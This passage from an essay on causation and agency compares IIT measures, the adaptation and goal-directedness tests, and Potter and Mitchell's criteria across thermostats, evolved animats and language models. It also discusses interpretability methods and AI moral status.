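2. Those nodes belong to the animat and not to its surroundings.
3. Therefore the animat caused the movement, at least in part.
4. A system that causes its own movements is an agent.

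The causal analysis can establish only the first step. The second depends on where the system's border lies, the third goes from a claim about part of the system to a claim about the whole, and the fourth depends on what an agent is. The first step holds for some very simple devices as fully as it does for any animat.

### A thermostat, a random device and an evolved animat

A simple thermostat has two sensors, one that turns on when the room is too cold and one that turns on when it is too warm. A memory bit turns on when the room is too cold, turns off when it is too warm, and otherwise keeps its state. The heater copies the bit. The bit's state one step earlier always causes the heater's state, with a strength of 1 bit, so the direct hidden ratio is 100 per cent. While the temperature is comfortable, the bit stays on because it was already on and the "too warm" sensor was off, a joint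 cause with a strength of 0.678 bits. Backtracking through these earlier causes therefore lowers the hidden ratio only partly, to 55 per cent for the whole chain if the room stays comfortable for 15 steps.

The two-part definition of an agent, which requires a self-defined border as well as internal causes, may not rule out the thermostat. Engineers commonly build a memory bit from two gates that feed into each other. Like the earlier pair of nodes that copied each other, these gates can form a complex for as long as the room stays comfortable, which could be days. The heater's state still has an entirely internal cause. This thermostat fails the definition only if a border that lasts for days is not stable enough. Anyone who uses the definition must either accept the thermostat as a minimal agent or add another condition.

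The second device has a motor that copies an internal bit, which physical noise resets at every step. The motor's state has an internal cause of 1 bit. Because the random bit itself has no cause in the network, backtracking stops after one step and the hidden ratio is 100 per cent, higher than for the thermostat. If we move the source of noise outside the casing and let a sensor read it, the ratio drops to zero, although the device moves just as randomly.

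This device does originate its movements, in the sense that nothing in its surroundings determines them, but it does not control them. The hidden ratio cannot distinguish a movement that the system controlled from one that only started inside it.

Evolution settled in advance what an evolved animat would do in every situation, and natural selection likewise produced animals' inborn reflexes and their ability to learn. One could argue that the animat's internal causes therefore belong to evolution rather than to the animat. But if getting its rules from outside disqualified a system from being an agent, it would be hard to say when an animal starts to qualify.

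The causal analysis also cannot show where the rules came from. If a programmer copied an evolved animat's logic tables into a new network by hand, every α and every Φ would be the same in both. Accounts of agency differ on whether this difference in origin matters.

### Existing for oneself as a condition for causing

In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi and colleagues base their account of agency on a claim about existence. They hold that only a complex, which they call an intrinsic entity and identify with a conscious being, exists in its own right. In their view, everything else, including rocks, cars and human bodies, exists only relative to a conscious observer. When a rock rolls downhill and crushes an empty car, a causal analysis can identify the rock as the cause, but they call this an extrinsic cause, or "dust causing dust".

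They illustrate the difference with a raised hand. If someone raises it to ask a question, the causal process begins in the complex that corresponds to the conscious decision, probably in the back of the cortex. If the hand rises during deep sleep because of a burst of activity in the spinal cord, the process begins among many tiny entities, and the person does not cause the movement. Both processes end in much the same way, with motor neurons activating muscles. They differ in where they begin, so direct causes of the kind Juel and colleagues measured would not show whether the person caused the movement.

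This requirement is much stricter than having a high hidden ratio. Suppose someone decides not to drink alcohol but drinks anyway because of an overwhelming urge. Tononi and colleagues count the urge as extrinsic if it began outside the main complex, even though it began in the person's own brain. By the same reasoning, hidden nodes outside an animat's complex could cause all its movements without the movements being the animat's own.

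An intrinsic entity that produces effects outside itself can count as an autonomous agent. To have free will, the entity must also be conscious of alternatives, weigh reasons, decide, and control the action that follows. A driver absorbed in music on an empty road is conscious and in control of the car but is not exercising free will, because no choice comes to mind. An animat with a complex of two or three nodes could therefore be at most an autonomous agent without free will.

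Randomness does not help the second device qualify as an agent. Tononi and colleagues think that free choices are largely predictable over a few seconds, because a person with strong reasons should choose the same way again in the same circumstances. They still require some indeterminism at the smallest scale, since each elementary unit must have an alternative with a probability above zero. A perfectly deterministic gate would fail this requirement if it were an elementary unit, but a physical gate consists of smaller parts.

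The argument has two gaps. First, the formula for α does not depend on whether the nodes belong to a complex, so the claim that only intrinsic entities really cause does not follow from the causal analysis. Someone can accept every calculated cause and still reject that claim. Second, the verdict on the raised hand depends on where a causal process begins, but Tononi and colleagues say their method for analysing such processes over many steps is still in development.

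They propose experiments in which a subject would move a hand because of a tap on a tendon, magnetic stimulation of the motor cortex, a spontaneous urge, or deliberation about which charity should receive a donation. Researchers could then compare brain activity across these cases while the outward movement stayed the same.

### Adapting when actions have different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. By this definition, a rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. The definition is meant for AI safety, where the worry is a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend.

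Their main example is a mouse on an icy floor. It chooses to go left or right, ends up where it intended with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with a probability of

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

while choosing left gets it with a probability of 0.30. If an experimenter changes the 0.9 to 0.1, the two values swap. A mouse that learns of the change and starts choosing left has adapted its policy.

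Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable, such as the mouse's choice or its position, a second variable for the mechanism behind it. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism behind the position is how slippery the ice is. Experimenters change one mechanism and check whether another responds while the rest are held fixed. If the policy responds because the choice affects a particular outcome, the choice is a decision and the outcome is what the agent is trying to influence.

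A thermostat by itself fails this test. If its heater began to cool the room, it would keep switching the heater on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, they count the training process as an agent but usually not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts.

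The same applies to the block-catching animat, which does not adapt by itself. If we swapped its motors' effects so that M1 moved it right and M2 moved it left, its logic tables would stay the same. It would still turn on M2 in the same situations as before, even though M2 now moved it left. Rerunning evolution with the motors swapped should produce networks suited to the new arrangement, so the system that adapts is evolution and the animat together. The random device does not adapt by itself, and counting its creation process as part of the system changes this only if someone designed the device to achieve something.

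In their summary of *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues add that whether something is a decision depends on the variables chosen for the model. This matters for a path-following animat that learns in each trial what the turn symbols mean. Its rule for turning at a 0 changes when a different turn leads to the goal, but the complete rule that takes each state of its nodes to the next stays the same. The animat therefore passes the test if we call the turning rule its policy, but fails if we call the complete rule its policy.

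In a related objection, a reader commenting below the same summary argues that systems that can reflect and plan may switch their policy after a single event, so it is risky to separate fixed policies sharply from passing events. The reader also thinks that agency is a matter of degree.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, offer such a graded measure. They likewise object that the earlier method provides only a yes or no and requires someone to label the mechanisms by hand. Their measure tests how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given goal, compared with assuming that it chooses at random. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, which assigns a value to each outcome, it is

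$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \left[ \sum_D \left( \ln \pi'(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \ln \frac{1}{|D|} \right) \right].$$

Here $D$ is a decision with $|D|$ options and $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for it. The alternatives $\pi'$ are the most random policies that achieve each possible level of success at $U$, so an incompetent system can still count as pursuing a goal. A mouse that can see the cheese and always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, while one that goes towards it 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19.

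A device that chooses uniformly at random scores zero for every goal, which is the right result for the second device. A thermostat scores above zero, but so does one wired backwards, because consistently avoiding a goal is as predictable as pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that scores for avoiding a goal could be made negative. The measure depends on decisions and the information available for them, so two animats that respond identically to the same sensor histories get the same score, even if their hidden nodes behave differently.

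### Agency in degrees

Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, ask how a whole organism can be a cause. They reject explanations that attribute its action to some subset of its parts, which make the organism merely the place where causes operate. An analysis that attributes an animat's move to nodes B, C and D is an explanation of this kind. On this view, a hidden ratio of 100 per cent would mean that the surroundings were not a direct cause of the move, but not that the whole animat was the cause.

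Their example is a bacterium that swims towards food. Biologists know the pathway from the receptor that detects food to the flagellum that propels the cell. The cell's metabolic state constantly modifies this pathway, so experimenters find a simple chain of causes only when they hold that state constant. The causes of the animats' moves also depend on context, as the two moves to the right at steps 15 and 32 showed, but the IIT method still selects particular nodes as causes of each move.

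Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria, each a matter of degree. The last column applies them to a block-catching animat.

| Criterion | What it requires | A block-catching animat |
|---|---|---|
| Thermodynamic autonomy | A physical boundary and work that keeps the system out of equilibrium with its surroundings | None |
| Persistence | A pattern that lasts; in organisms, by continually renewing itself | Lasts for its trials but does nothing to maintain itself |
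| Endogenous activity | Activity that does not merely respond to input | Some, if hidden nodes keep each other active |
| Holistic integration | Parts that constantly affect one another | None in feed-forward networks, some in recurrent ones |
| Low-level indeterminacy | Smallest parts whose present state does not fix the next | None, since its gates are deterministic |
| Multiple realisability | Different detailed states that have the same effect | Some, since many network states lead to the same movement |
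| Historicity | A past that explains why the system is set up as it is | Thousands of generations of selection |
| Agent-level normativity | Outcomes that are good or bad for the whole system | Partly, since selection acts on the whole animat |

Under the criterion of historicity, the fact that evolution set the animat's rules counts in favour of its agency, not against it. Potter and Mitchell distinguish the cause that triggers an action from the causes that structured the system to respond in that way. A food chemical means something good to a bacterium because moving towards it helped the bacterium's ancestors to survive. Potter and Mitchell think that reasons, which need not be conscious, come from this kind of history. The network that a programmer copied by hand would lack that history unless we let it inherit the original's.

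The comparison between animats and organisms is imperfect because natural selection favors organisms that survive and reproduce, while in the block task an experimenter chose to reward catching small blocks. Potter and Mitchell allow for other selection criteria in principle, but it is debatable whether a missed block is bad for the animat or only for its score.

It is also unclear how the criteria combine. Potter and Mitchell call each criterion necessary, but they also treat all of them as dimensions on which systems vary. If a zero on any criterion excludes agency, the animat is not an agent, because it lacks thermodynamic autonomy, and the rest of the table is irrelevant. If not, the animat has an uneven profile and no overall verdict. Potter and Mitchell seem to accept profiles, since they argue that no single parameter can measure agency and mention measures of autonomy and integrated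 information as ways to quantify parts of a profile. The animats with high Φ and a low hidden ratio, or the reverse, fit this view well.

### Where the accounts disagree about one animat

If any animat so far is an agent, a good candidate is the path-following one that scored high on the hidden ratio, on the interventional version of $A_4$ and on Φ.

By the two-part definition, the animat qualifies as an agent if its border is stable enough. It would probably score high on MacDermott and colleagues' measure for the goal of staying on the path, but a feed-forward network with the same responses would get the same score. The result of Kenton and colleagues' test depends on what we call the animat's policy. Under Potter and Mitchell's criteria, the animat's history and integration count in its favor, but it doesn't maintain itself as a living thing does.

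By the IIT standard in *Only what exists can cause*, a simulated animat does not exist for itself and causes nothing, because its network is a program on a digital computer. Tononi and Koch say in *Consciousness* that a simulated brain and its Φ value are both virtual, just as a simulated star does not bend the space around the computer. An animat's Φ is therefore the value that a physical circuit with the same transition table would have. If engineers built the animat's nodes as physical parts that affected each other in the same way, the circuit could contain a very small intrinsic entity that exists for itself and causes things.

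These accounts can conflict even if each is right about the network, because they address different questions. Someone who wants to know whether a system will find another route to its goal when its actions stop working should use the test of adaptation, and knowing the animat's Φ would not help. Someone who thinks that an action requires a conscious subject will consider the animat's ability to adapt irrelevant.

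### The program or the chip

The same disagreement applies to present AI systems, most of which run on digital computers. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) examined whether a computer that simulates a system also has that system's causal structure, in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*. In their example, described in *Only what exists can cause*, a circuit of four logic gates forms a single complex with many mechanisms. A simple programmable computer of 117 gates can reproduce everything the four gates do, but as a whole it has no integrated information. Only fragments of it, such as its memory registers and clock, have any, and their causal structures would be the same whatever the computer was simulating.

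Tononi and colleagues conclude that the computer does not exist for itself and so cannot cause anything. They say this is true whatever the size of the computer or the simulated system, but they leave aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones, whose hardware imitates the brain. An analysis of the hardware would find many separate causal links between transistors, but not the program's decision causing the output.

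The objection therefore concerns how engineers build computers, not the materials they use. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) allows that a silicon brain would be conscious as we are if its physical parts had a causal structure like a natural brain's. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the properties that matter in IIT are neither computational nor distinctively biological. A language model could then cause its answers on one chip but not on another, even if it gave the same answers on both.

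Functionalists, who think what matters is how a system's states work together, find this hard to accept. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) criticises IIT's view of conventional computers using variations on a thought experiment in which artificial parts gradually replace someone's neurons. If each part does the same job as the neuron it replaces, the person's behaviour never changes, including what they say about their own experience. Shanahan doesn't reject IIT or functionalism outright, and suggests waiting for human-level AI before deciding whether to ascribe consciousness to it.

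*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) takes up the example of Findlay and colleagues from the functionalist side. It accepts that the relevant structure must come from a system's own physical organisation and not from labels that an interpreter adds. But it treats two states as equivalent if they lead to the same future behaviour under every possible sequence of inputs. This removes the difference on which IIT relies, because a recurrent network and an unfolded one that behaves identically then have the same structure. In the thermostat, a single memory bit and a pair of gates that always agree both reduce to two states, "heating" and "not heating".

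For safety, analyzing the program is usually more useful than analyzing the hardware. If an AI system's actions harm people, the harm is the same even if we attribute those actions to many tiny parts of the hardware rather than to the system as a whole. Kenton and colleagues' test can be run on the program's inputs and outputs without knowing which chip it uses. If IIT is right about consciousness and responsibility, the hardware matters more for those questions.

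### Why α is out of reach for a language model

Even if we choose the program as the level of analysis, nobody can calculate the exact causes of a language model's output. A layer of 4,096 units would have about $10^{2466}$ pairs of occurrence and candidate cause if each unit had only two states. Real units take a wide range of values, and Albantakis points out that these would have to be suitably divided into discrete states before some of her measures could apply.

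Applying the IIT method to a language model would still pose a problem on a faster computer, because the method weights every possible state equally, and almost all combinations of the model's activity would never arise from any text. The resulting α would mostly describe how the model behaves in states far outside its normal operation.

The hidden ratio would also be hard to interpret for language models. Most current models compute the next token (a word or piece of a word) by passing text through a long series of layers without loops, so tracing causes back through the layers always leads to the input text. Without the 15-step limit, a line of 100 copying nodes would have a hidden ratio of 99 per cent, although it would still be a delayed reflex. Deeper models could therefore score higher just because they have more layers.

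Many systems also pick each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model calculates. If the random number generator counts as part of the system, some of the output has an internal source for the same reason that the random device's movements do.

### Text that a model writes and reads back

A language model usually adds each token to the text, then reads the extended text to produce the next one. Some systems write long passages of reasoning before they answer. Whether these passages count as memory or as sensor input depends on where the system's border is drawn. This is an inference from how the hidden ratio works, not a published result.

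Moving the border can change the hidden ratio without changing the system or its behaviour. For example, a system writes a mark on a page or leaves it blank. At the next step, its output is on only if the page has a mark and a user's signal is also on. When the output comes on, the mark and the signal together are the cause, with a causal strength of 2 bits. If the border encloses only the network, both are sensor input and the hidden ratio is zero. If the border also encloses the page, the mark is internal and the ratio is 50 per cent.

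Neither border is obviously right. The page works like memory, because the system wrote the mark and depends on it later. But if a user or another program can edit the page between steps, the system cannot tell its own mark from someone else's, and the page works more like a sensor. The border could depend on who can change the text, in which case it might differ between a private record of reasoning and a shared document.

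Language models also commonly store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid repeating calculations. These results are inside the network, but the text and the model's fixed parameters determine them completely, so backtracking through them leads to the text again. The stored results therefore don't give the model an independent memory of what it has read.

Where the border is drawn also affects integration. A network without loops has a Φ of zero, but the network and page together contain a loop, because what the network writes affects what it does next. At the level of the program, the pair might therefore form a complex that neither forms alone. IIT's proponents would still reply that the program is the wrong thing to analyse.

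### Causal methods for large models

Researchers already use interventions to study how a language model produced an output without searching through every set of units. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, such as one asking for the capital of France and another for the capital of Italy. They then repeat the second run, but replace one component's activity with its activity from the first. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

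The result depends on the direction of the replacement, for the same reason that definitions of a cause disagreed about the forest fire. Suppose either of two components is enough to produce an answer. Disabling one in a run that gives the answer changes nothing, so neither appears to matter, but activating one in a run that does not give the answer produces it. If the answer needs both components, disabling either one removes the answer, and activating only one does not produce it. Disabling a component is a but-for test, while activating one is closer to the IIT method, which in deterministic networks finds sets that guarantee the outcome.

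Patching is computationally feasible because it compares the model with one alternative prompt instead of averaging over every possible state. Testing 1,000 components individually takes 1,000 runs. But the result depends on the choice of alternative prompt, and testing components one at a time can miss causes that only work together.

Attribution graphs show in more detail how a model produced one output. Researchers train a substitute for parts of the model, made of "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. For a given prompt, they calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output, keep the largest contributions, and check the resulting graph by intervening on the original model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used such methods to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhyming words were active before the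 model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the feature for one of these words, the model could write a line that ended in another.

The analysis identifies what the active internal features represent and shows that they influence later words. A hidden ratio would show only that much of the cause was internal, so the analysis is better evidence of planning than a high ratio would be. However, the graph's accuracy depends on how closely the substitute matches the original, and each graph covers only one output for one prompt.

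Neither method settles whether the model is an agent. Both start from a network whose inputs and outputs someone has already chosen, so they cannot find the model's boundary, and they do not test whether its parts form an integrated whole. A plan for a rhyme could also be a fixed response to requests for poetry, one that would not change if rhyming had different consequences.

An experimenter could combine methods such as patching with the test of adaptation. For example, they could tell a model that two commands in a computer system have swapped their effects, and observe whether it now uses the other command to reach the same result. Patching could then help identify which components carried the information about the swap. The model's parameters would stay fixed, so this test has the same ambiguity as the one for the path-following animat. A model that switched commands would have adapted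 if its policy is how it uses the two commands, but not if its policy is the complete rule from text to output.

### Agency and moral status

Agency has two roles in discussions of the moral status of AI. It may make a system responsible for what it does, or it may give others a reason to take the system's interests into account.

Tononi and colleagues base responsibility on intrinsic causation. They think digital computers as currently built have no significant causal structure of their own and so cannot be responsible for anything, however intelligently they act. They say this has important legal implications for how we build and operate computers, presumably that responsibility stays with the people who do so. In their view, human responsibility also grows through "self-changing actions", free choices that alter the connections in one's own brain. A Markov Brain's rules stay fixed during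 its life, so its actions could not change it in this way even if it were a physical circuit.

One can reach the same legal conclusion without IIT, because a court can hold a company liable for its software without deciding whether the software exists for itself. Potter and Mitchell's view is also more limited. They think agent causation is necessary but not sufficient for free will, which also requires the ability to reason about one's own reasons.

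The case for taking an AI system's interests into account usually rests on features other than internal causation. The philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, with colleagues, argued in 2024 that AI systems might deserve moral consideration because they are conscious or because they are "robustly agentic", with capacities such as setting goals, planning, and acting on their own beliefs and desires. Researchers can look for such capacities in how a system reasons and behaves, without calculating what share of an action's cause was internal.

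An IIT proponent would object to treating agency as a separate route to moral status. On that theory, a system that plans and pursues goals without being a complex has no point of view from which anything could go well or badly. *What we are is more than what we do* calls complex behaviour meaningless unless a conscious being performs it. If so, moral status depends on consciousness alone, and an animat with a high hidden ratio and a Φ of zero would have no more moral claim on us than the thermostat with a single memory bit.
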